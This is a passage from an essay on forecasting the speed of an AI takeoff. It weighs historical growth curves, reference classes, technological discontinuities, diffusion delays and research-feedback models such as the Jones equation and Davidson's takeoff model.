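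As of early October 2026, that date is about five weeks away, and world population is not approaching infinity. It was growing by about 1% a year in 2020. Births per woman had fallen by half since the early 1950s, so growth stopped speeding up as population rose soon after the paper appeared. Others have since fitted similar curves with later dates. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years.

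The economist David Roodman used the same equation for world output but added chance. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a paper dated June 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, treats history as one of many paths that the economy could have taken from the same start. On another path an epidemic might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years. In rough form, his model is

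$$\text{growth rate}=s\,y^B+\delta+\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is now world output, $\delta$ covers steady losses such as depreciation, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock at every instant. With data from 10,000 BC onwards, he estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

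Such a series of doublings takes a finite total time. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Without the random shocks, all the later doublings together would take about 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because he starts from the size of the economy in 2019 rather than its recent growth, which was slower than the curve implies. He calculates a probability of about $10^{-69}$ that output never explodes. This assumes that the model is right, and the chance that it is wrong must be vastly larger.

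Roodman doesn't take the projection of infinite output literally, writing that it "collides with the laws of physics." He suggests that output might instead rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. On either reading, the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He also warns that a model with a single variable may fail to reproduce both the long early stagnation and the recent takeoff, and that his way of modelling chance, chosen partly to keep the mathematics tractable, may misjudge how random history was.

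He differs from von Foerster and his colleagues more in these cautions than in his mathematics. They named a day, while he gives a distribution and asks what it might mean. Both forecasts assume that the link between size and growth will hold, and adding chance to the model doesn't make its forecast reliable if that link breaks.

American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, without the acceleration that Roodman's equation predicts. Hanson's growth modes fit this more naturally, because they predict steady growth between transitions. Roodman replies that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth should be steady. The usual models produce steady growth because their builders assume that some input grows steadily. The most natural candidate for that input is population, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while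 growth in output per person hardly changed.

### What so few transitions can show

The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks comes from three past speed-ups. By the small-sample rule, the next one has an even chance of falling outside their range, even if all four are perfectly comparable. One of the three isn't comparable, because it compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population. With only the other two, the next speed-up has a two-in-three chance of falling outside their range. Yudkowsky's objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, that farming and industry differ too much from self-improving AI, would weaken the comparison further.

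The early data are also poor. Scholars estimate ancient populations from evidence such as Chinese and Roman censuses, according to Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of Roodman's work, but no such records exist for hunters. Hanson's hunting mode depends on a handful of population estimates covering two million years. The geneticists he relied on said only that they could not reject exponential growth over that period, which is much weaker than finding that growth was steady.

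The predicted doubling time depends heavily on the dates assumed for hunting. If the same growth in the hunting population had taken 200,000 years instead of two million, the doubling time for hunting would be a tenth as long, about 22,000 years. The speed-up from hunting to farming would fall from about 246 to 25, and a repeat of it would give a doubling time of about 13 weeks. The speed-up from brains to hunting would rise tenfold, and a repeat of it would give a day and a half. The speed-up from farming to industry would not change, and a repeat of it would still give 2.3 weeks.

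Ben Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion about the accelerating curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, writing that "we are in a state of significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates". The predicted date of infinite growth also depends on the period of data used. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, data from the years 0 to 500 imply infinite growth between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 imply it around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 imply it in the late twentieth century. Hanson's accelerating curve reached infinity in 2004.

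He rejected that curve because its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes. But such a curve has only two or three adjustable parameters, and a model with eight will nearly always fit more closely. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman complained that almost no one in this literature, including Hanson, had systematically measured how well models fit relative to their complexity. So it remains unclear whether the farming and industrial revolutions were separate events or the steeper parts of one acceleration.

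Even perfect data on world output wouldn't show who is responsible for the growth, which matters a great deal in a takeoff. If output doubled in two weeks, the total would be the same whether one company produced all the growth or millions shared it. Hanson therefore had to use other evidence. *Outside View of Singularity* argues that with each new growth mode, the first to adopt it have gained less over everyone else. He suggests three reasons: fewer generations now pass in each doubling, people can share ideas without displacing one another, and economies depend on each other more. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

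A commenter on the post replied that rivals could copy farms and factories by looking at them, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. This is a good objection because Hanson's second reason depends on ideas leaking. Estimating how easily they leak from AI companies requires evidence about those companies, which growth rates since the Stone Age don't provide.

### More people, more ideas

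Defenders of the historical argument answer most of these objections by saying that the record supports a mechanism as well as a trend, and that the forecast can depend on the mechanism even if the curves are unreliable. In this mechanism, more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. The economist Simon Kuznets gave a version of the first step in 1960, when he pointed out that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everybody can use. Ronald Lee and Michael Kremer later modeled the whole loop mathematically.

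One person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, so an economy that doubles its workers, machines and land can roughly double its output with the technology it has. If it doubles its technology too, output more than doubles. Roodman shows that when every input, including technology, depends on past output, growth almost never settles at a steady rate. In one of his simulations, lowering most of the starting values from 0.03117 to 0.03107 turns a growth explosion around 1800 into permanent poverty.

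The mechanism also explains why growth stopped accelerating. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* dates the break in the feedback loop to about 1880. As people grew richer, they began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas. AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of researchers, because a richer economy can always build more computers. This would explain how an explosion could follow two centuries of steady growth, which a trend line alone can't explain.

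Kremer tested the idea by comparing societies that had long been cut off from one another, asking whether those with more people at the start had advanced faster. This comparison is better evidence for a mechanism than a good fit to a single series such as world population. But population is far from the whole explanation, since the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and not in China or India, which had many more people. Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may no longer predict accelerating growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. He also thinks the model exaggerates innovation's role in premodern growth.

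Karnofsky argues that the case for explosive growth doesn't depend on the historical pattern being real. Most standard growth models imply explosive growth once machines can do both research and production, and he uses the history only as further support. This position is stronger than Hanson's extrapolation, but it is a different kind of forecast because it starts from what AI would be able to do. The speed it predicts depends on things that can't be learned from growth rates alone, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It also doesn't imply a doubling time of two weeks, which comes only from assuming that the next speed-up will be as large as the earlier ones.

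## Choosing between rival historical comparisons

People compare AI takeoff with economic growth and with other histories, which suggest anything from an abrupt transformation to none at all. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* compares three of these reference classes. taw, a contributor to the forum Less Wrong, had placed belief in an intelligence explosion among "beliefs in coming of a new world", which taw said had never come true. Hanson had grouped the explosion itself with growth transitions such as the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky proposed a class containing the origin of life and the point at which human design joined evolution as a source of complex things. In both cases, someone who expected the world to continue much as before would have greatly underestimated the change.

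Yudkowsky didn't expect to win the argument with historical comparisons, because people will be able to find one that fits whatever happens. If one AI suddenly pulls away from the rest of the world, they can compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they can compare it to the invention of farming, and if nothing happens, they can compare the predictions to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He called this "reference class tennis" because each side answers one reference class with another, and no rule decides which is right.

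Some of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each comparison measures.

| Past cases | What they suggest about takeoff | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | It won't happen | How often people who held such beliefs were right |
| The origin of life and of human intelligence | Abrupt change, much faster than anything before | How quickly new abilities appeared |
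| Farming and industry | The whole economy speeds up enormously | World output |
| Individual technologies | Mostly steady progress with a few large jumps | Performance on one chosen metric |
| Electricity and computing | Effects that take decades to arrive | How long users take to profit from a working technology |

A technology can improve abruptly and still spread slowly, so someone who compares AI to electricity need not disagree with someone who compares it to the origin of life. The first may be forecasting how quickly AI will spread, and the second how abruptly it will improve.

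The failed prophecies are the weakest of these comparisons because they form a class of beliefs, and are relevant to takeoff only if people believe in it for the same sort of reasons. Even then, a record of no successes doesn't justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives the next case a $1/(n+2)$ probability of success after $n$ failures and no successes. After a hundred failed prophecies, that would be about 1%. The estimate also depends on which predictions the class includes, since a forecast of the Industrial Revolution would have been a correct prediction of a new world.

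### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, is the most systematic count of sudden advances in technology. The group had substantially expanded it by 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, by searching online, drawing on what they knew and asking other people. For each one they chose metrics with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton that one person could gin in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

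They measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a metric had been rising by $r$ a year, and a new record added $\Delta y$ after $\Delta t$ years, the size of the jump was

$$\frac{\Delta y}{r}-\Delta t.$$

In their example, a metric had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would normally take 100 years, but only five have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, they did the same calculation with the logarithm of the metric. They called a jump large if it represented at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

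They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
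- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

The size of a jump depends heavily on the metric. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and an early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. Yet nuclear weapons weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating one.

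A forecaster could take several base rates from this study. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The average rate was about one jump per thousand years of a trend, which would give about a 1% chance in any decade. These jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts offers the results only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even so, the study led Grace to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". Before the study was complete, an AI Impacts page on artificial general intelligence, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, had called the base rate "extremely low" based on around five verified cases.

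Neither of the two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition error rates, had a jump of even ten years. But AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so in a fast-moving field even an extremely abrupt takeoff could fall below that threshold. METR's measure of task length, for example, has been doubling every seven months. If that length rose a hundredfold overnight, the jump would be worth just under four years and AI Impacts wouldn't count it. To reach ten years, it would have to rise more than 100,000-fold.

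The study's most useful finding for takeoff may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress usually coincided with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discoveries of the late 1980s, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old trend.

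People can also choose a metric to make a jump disappear. In a dispute about nuclear weapons in the comments on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader objected to accounts that "deliberately pick the time window and the metric" to fit a story. AI Impacts reduced this problem by applying the same standard to every trend and by also publishing results that showed no jump. For instance, its researchers had expected penicillin to produce a jump in some measure of syphilis, and reported that it didn't.

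### From apes to humans

The best-known precedent for an abrupt takeoff is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and humans then became vastly more capable, far faster than anything had earlier in evolution. If a small biological change made that much difference, a modest improvement to an AI near human level might too. In one version of the argument, the change that mattered was brain size, so adding computing hardware could bring outsized gains. Pope rejects another version in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In that version, evolution slowly built human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could supply them, and training an AI might likewise produce an inner process that learns faster than the training does.

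Christiano objects that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees did not survive by doing science or handing down knowledge, so evolution may have left out simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Once those skills became an advantage, the changes came quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should make such improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

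AI Impacts' data give Christiano's argument some support. Metrics for features that were not a product's main purpose, together with other measures of product features such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. For example, the Paris Gun broke the altitude record by a factor of about 25, but its designers wanted to frighten Parisians, and nobody had been working steadily to send shells higher. However, the sample is too biased towards suspected jumps to settle the question.

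In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo found the objection plausible but far from convincing. The objection assumes that simple changes would have made apes much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will keep finding and making the equivalent changes. He gave the first assumption about a 50% chance of being true and the second about 30%, and stressed that these numbers were very rough.

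His doubts about the apes start from the possibility that culture was of little use to them until their other abilities had improved. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$. The average number of attempts up to the first failure is

$$\frac{1}{1-p},$$

which is 10 if $p$ is 90% and 20 if $p$ is 95%. A small improvement in copying doubles the time for which a skill survives and can be built on. In that case the benefits of culture would have risen steeply even if evolution had been selecting for it all along, and something similar could happen with AI.

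Developers can also overlook things. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the networks' limits. Ngo suspects that nobody who had seen chimpanzees but never a human would have predicted how much chimpanzees stood to gain from culture. Developers also rely on automated training that they understand poorly, and they may end up training for whatever is easiest to measure, much as evolution did.

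A separate objection, which AI Impacts suggests, is that humans may owe their success to superior group intelligence, through innovations such as language, rather than to vastly superior individual minds. A person raised without access to other people's knowledge would not get far in physics. If culture explains much of the gap between apes and humans, comparing one ape's brain with one human's overstates what a small change to a brain can do. Language models also learn from an enormous stock of human writing, so they have already had much of the benefit our ancestors gained when they began to accumulate knowledge. They could still benefit from new ways of sharing what they learn with one another, such as the common memory in AI 2027.

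Evolution therefore shows that a general and gradual process can produce an abrupt change in what its products can do. But we can't use it to estimate how likely such a change is in AI research, or whether it would take weeks or years. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* also rejects Christiano's objection, but grants that evolution is not much of a guide to whether progress in AI will be smooth.

### How long technologies take to spread

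Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on a different part of history in "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations, who also change how they work. They expect this last stage to take decades because it can go no faster than people and institutions can change.

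Electricity is their main example. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's effect on productivity was still hard to find. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners rearranged whole factories around the flow of production, which also meant hiring and training people differently and learning by trial and error what worked. Economists had noticed a similar delay with computers.

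Narayanan and Kapoor see the same obstacles with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients looked accurate to its developer, but an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, but it shows how counting users can exaggerate adoption.

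One objection to the comparison with electric motors is that AI might do much of the work of adoption itself, whereas motors couldn't redesign a factory. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that early AI systems need a lot of tedious work before a company can use them, but that a system able to join the company like a remote employee would fit into existing arrangements. It could read the manuals, write the connecting software and ask colleagues for help when it got stuck. It still couldn't grant itself regulatory approval or make a hospital trust it, so the objection applies much better to office work than to medicine or construction.

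It applies best inside an AI company, because a developer that uses its own model for research needs no outside customers and its staff know the technology as well as anyone. The history of diffusion is therefore good evidence about a takeoff in world output but poor evidence about a takeoff in what the most advanced systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor have since agreed with Kokotajlo and other forecasters that sufficiently general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The remaining dispute is largely about whether it will arrive soon, and the history of factories in the 1890s offers little evidence about that.

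### The argument for deferring to history

Someone who wants a historical comparison to override a detailed account of AI has to argue roughly that the past cases share with AI whatever drives the outcome, and that people who reason from the details of a new case do worse than people who go by the base rate. They can then conclude that a forecaster should start from the base rate and give little weight to reasons why AI is different.

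Reference class tennis is mainly an objection to the claim about shared causes. If several reasonable-looking classes lead to incompatible forecasts, they can't all share the causes that will drive the new event's outcome, and the outside view alone doesn't identify the one that does. Yudkowsky suspected that people usually begin with a conclusion, search for a class that supports it, and present the result as the outside view. He proposed listing the past events without labels and asking how much people can learn from them about the new one.

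Hanson denies that there is one true analogy, in a passage quoted in *Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013). He prefers to rely on categories "found useful by a substantial intellectual community working on related problems". He argues that new concepts are easy to invent and should be tested on familiar subjects, where people know enough to check them, and that the distant future is the worst place to try them out. By this standard, "economic growth" deserves more trust than "recursive self-improvement", which had no track record.

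This is a good reason to be suspicious of new concepts, but it doesn't settle which historical comparison to use. Many economists study long-run growth and many study the spread of technology, and both groups have tested their concepts on real data. Hanson's calculation from the growth research gives an economy that doubles in weeks, while Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the research into how technology spreads and expect change over decades. A concept can also work well for one task and badly for another. Growth rates are useful for comparing countries or forecasting next year's output, but nobody has a comparable record of using them to predict the next economic revolution.

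The claim that detailed reasoning does worse than comparison with past cases rests largely on studies of people who planned their own shopping and homework. Yudkowsky replied that his prediction was of a different kind, because the students in those studies named the day they would finish, whereas he claimed only that some AI would eventually improve itself and outpace the rest of the world. A vaguer claim is less likely to be overconfident, but it is also much harder to score, so it is difficult to find out whether this sort of reasoning works.

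For decades the speed of a single computer processor rose along a steady trend, which broke down in about 2004. *Model Combination and Adjustment* cites this as a success for reasoning from the details, since anyone who understood how much heat chips produced could have predicted it. A reader wondered whether that was hindsight, so Muehlhauser had a researcher look through the industry's official technology roadmaps. The researcher's preliminary findings, posted in the comments, were mixed. Engineers had identified the main obstacles well in advance and accurately predicted when they would become serious. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the trend would stop, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still set speed targets close to the trend, which turned out to be far too high.

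Hanson's 2008 post also advised readers to give less weight to the details of a particular case. It told them to "expect to hear excuses" for why the next transition would be an exception, and suggested that people like detailed reasoning because it lets them show off what they know. Yudkowsky was referring to this passage when he objected to using a reference class to close a discussion. Hanson denied that this was his aim and said he had warned against relying too much on the inside view, not against exploring it. Yudkowsky thought this was hardly better if people could discuss his arguments but lost standing by believing them.

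A commenter distinguished predicting that someone's evidence will be weak from refusing to hear it, which seems right. Hanson was entitled to make the prediction, but it can't replace looking at the evidence, because the base rate of bad arguments doesn't show which arguments are bad. The advice to discount is therefore only as strong as the other two steps, and both are weak for takeoff.

### Making the choice less arbitrary

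One remedy is to choose the reference classes before seeing what they imply. A forecaster who commits to "all general-purpose technologies since 1700" before looking up how fast each one spread can't quietly drop inconvenient cases. AI Impacts came close to this when it kept penicillin in its study. It may be too late to do this for takeoff as a whole, since everyone in the debate already knows that Hanson's class points to weeks and electricity to decades. It could still work for narrower questions whose answers nobody has looked up, such as how often automating part of a research process sped up the whole.

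Muehlhauser recommended using several classes at once and giving each a weight according to its relevance. He also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. If class $i$ gives the event a probability $p_i$ and has weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, the combined probability is

$$P=\sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

As an invented example, suppose three reference classes give chances of 90%, 10% and 1% that AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. With weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, the combined estimate is about 22%. Swapping the weights of the 90% and 1% classes raises it to about 40%. Choosing the weights still requires judgement about which history matters, but stating them lets other people see that judgement and how much the estimate depends on it.

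Forecasters should combine the probabilities, not the durations. A forecaster evenly split between two weeks and forty years should not expect a takeoff of about twenty years, which neither history suggests. Weighting the classes also does not require assuming that only one is right. A reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* pointed to research in which methods that allowed for a mixture of models did better than methods that assumed a single correct one. AI might well improve as suddenly as nuclear weapons did, while hospitals adopt it as slowly as electricity was adopted.

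One danger of weighting is that every class on the list gets some weight. In a comment on *Multitudinous outside views*, its author complains about people who use reference classes that don't work well only because they can't find better ones. A forecaster should be free to give a class no weight, and to reserve some weight for the possibility that none of the classes fits.

The most useful remedy is to name the causal feature that each class is meant to share with AI. Muehlhauser judged a class by whether its causal structure was similar to that of the new case, and some of AI Impacts' jumps illustrate this. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were much faster than ships, so the record speed jumped roughly fourfold in 1919. Intercontinental missiles followed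 the same pattern. Grace thinks someone watching the separate trends could have forecast the missile jump, because a rocket with enough range to cross an ocean has to be extremely fast.

Anyone who cites these cases as precedents for takeoff is then claiming that AI's contribution to research will stay small until AI crosses some threshold, such as working for weeks without supervision, and then rise suddenly. Others can test that claim against evidence. One reason to doubt it, which Ngo mentions, is that people can fill the gaps in what an AI does, so a system with serious weaknesses is already worth using. An aeroplane that could fly only halfway across the ocean was no use for crossing it, but an AI that can do half of a research project may save its owner a good deal of time. Finding out how much time it saves, and whether the remaining half becomes the bottleneck, requires evidence about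 AI research itself.

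## Models that use historical data to estimate feedback

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that forecasters build one causal model that fits all the historical comparisons instead of choosing between them. He listed a dozen facts that people might cite for or against an intelligence explosion, and they don't follow a common pattern. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear rating gains. Intel spent exponentially more on research, but its chips improved even faster than its spending grew. The evolution of human intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer with each step.

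All of these facts can be true at once. In Yudkowsky's view, each describes what a particular kind of effort achieved under particular conditions, so they aren't rival estimates of a single growth curve. A good model would reproduce them all. For example, it would treat progress in chess programs as the result of computing power and programmers' time, not just as a trend over time.

### Moore's law with faster engineers

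Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain and later a billion brains, with no change in the trend. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would supply the inventions needed to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as the cause, when it is the result of engineers' work and should speed up if the engineers become faster.

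Yudkowsky gave a deliberately naive calculation. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human engineers, and the engineers then run on the computers they design, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the whole infinite series takes 36. He didn't believe the 36-month figure, but he thought progress would be faster than the old trend.

Economists know this argument as the Lucas critique. In the 1970s many of them relied on the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation was higher. When the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a forecast of a new policy's effects should start from things the policy won't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. A takeoff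 would change the number of researchers and how fast they think, and every past trend in technology depended on both.

A causal model can predict changes that extrapolation would miss, as Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor shows. The reactor's behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, and after each early step the neutron level rose and then levelled off because $k$ was still below 1. Fermi predicted that after one more pull it would keep climbing, and it did, doubling every two minutes with $k$ at 1.0006. Someone who had only extended the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky used the reactor to explain the question of feedback in AI, and didn't claim that AI would behave like uranium.

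The main weakness of Yudkowsky's proposal is that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well as Fermi understood neutrons. An imaginary critic in his paper objects that people can count transistors, whereas "knowledge" and "difficulty" are made-up quantities, and that choosing others might give quite different answers. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect old trends to break once AI does the research, but it doesn't show how sharply. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could slow even if the researchers are very fast.

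### The feedback equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that includes both faster research and harder problems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let $L$ be research effort. Then the rate at which $A$ improves is

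$$\dot A=L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures the return to research effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as much effort produces improvements only twice as fast, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work. The other parameter, $\beta$, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is above zero, the same effort produces slower percentage growth as software gets better.

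Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. $L$ is then proportional to $A$, so the growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long. If $\lambda-\beta$ is 0.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. If it is −0.2, each takes about 115% as long.

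These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes six months, then ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take just under three years in the accelerating case and about ten years in the slowing one.

Forecasters can't observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but they can estimate the ratio between them from history. If research effort grows at a steady rate $g_R$ and software efficiency at a steady rate $g_A$, the equation implies that

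$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that growth would accelerate once AI did all the research, but it doesn't determine how sharply. Values of 1 and 0.8 give the same ratio as 0.5 and 0.4, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the previous one with the first pair and 93% as long with the second. Because data on steady growth can reveal only the ratio, even perfect data of this kind would leave the speed of takeoff uncertain.

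### Which history to use

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast AI software has improved. They assume that research effort has been tripling every year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. With that assumption, the choice of estimate decides whether the equation predicts acceleration:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What it covers | $\lambda/\beta$ |
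|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of model development | 2.1 |

A forecaster who uses the equation still faces the reference class problem, but now has to choose which past research will resemble research done by AI, instead of asking whether AI resembles farming or electricity. The reference class could be AI research since 2012, software in general or the whole economy. The Lucas critique also applies to the estimates, because they all come from years when people did the research and had more chips each year.

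The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions are much too optimistic. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people, but that ideas usually get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

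This shows that $\beta$ is above zero, which the feedback equation already allows. The important question is whether $\beta$ is greater than $\lambda$, and Thorstad's own example suggests that it isn't for chips. Over four decades of Moore's law, chip density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so $\lambda/\beta$ was nearly 5. If better chips had increased research effort in proportion, progress would have accelerated enormously.

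A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. Thorstad argues separately that computing power has grown exponentially, while performance at tasks such as chess has grown only linearly. One reply is that the shape of the curve depends on the units. Chess ratings are already on a kind of logarithmic scale, because a fixed difference in rating stands for fixed odds of winning. For takeoff, the relevant quantity is how much faster research goes when software improves, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the whole feedback loop is the same whatever scale they use to measure ability as an intermediate step.

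Better algorithms also improved chess programs much more than the hardware trend suggests. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, with a later program rated about 500 points higher that used about a fifth of the computing power. Thorstad also warns that progress may run into bottlenecks, an objection that is harder to answer.

### Whether chips would hold research back

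AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments and other work. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Hanson's way of combining two growth modes can also combine labour $L$ and experimental computing power $E$:

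$$(L^a+E^a)^{1/a}.$$

If $a$ is −1 and the two inputs start out equal, even unlimited labour can only double research output. If output is instead proportional to the square root of each input, a thousand times as much labour raises output about 32-fold, and adding more labour can raise it without limit. Researchers have tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of staff and chips, but the results were inconclusive.

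Some algorithms may also be useful only at larger scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a model's ability is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $T$ is the computing power used to train it. Once $A$ is greater than $T$, better software makes no difference until the company gets more chips. This would be a serious problem for forecasts of a takeoff driven by software alone. Historical estimates of software progress come from a period in which training computing power grew four- to fivefold every year, and part of that progress might have been impossible without it.

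Progress could also come in spurts. If training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, eliminating the computation for one only doubles overall efficiency. AI might improve whichever process is easier to test, and further gains might then have to wait until people improve the other.

Those who expect a faster takeoff reply that companies with plenty of AI labour and few chips could move towards ideas that need more thought and fewer experiments. The income from better AI also pays for more chips, although building them takes longer than rewriting software. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that acceleration would last long enough to reach superintelligence.

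### From parameters to takeoff speeds

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early attempt to turn these relationships into dates. It combines computing power and software efficiency into "effective compute", the computing power needed to get the same result with older software. Davidson used the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to do every task. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do 100%.

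Davidson's model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more. The wider the gap in effective compute between the two milestones, the slower the takeoff. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the parameters. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted in 2023 that AI would be able to do every task in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

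Davidson's takeoff is mostly over by the time AI can do all AI research, which is when the fastest part of the AI Futures Project's takeoff begins. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, and the second ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The third ends with superintelligence and includes an earlier milestone, when AI's lead over an AI project's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.

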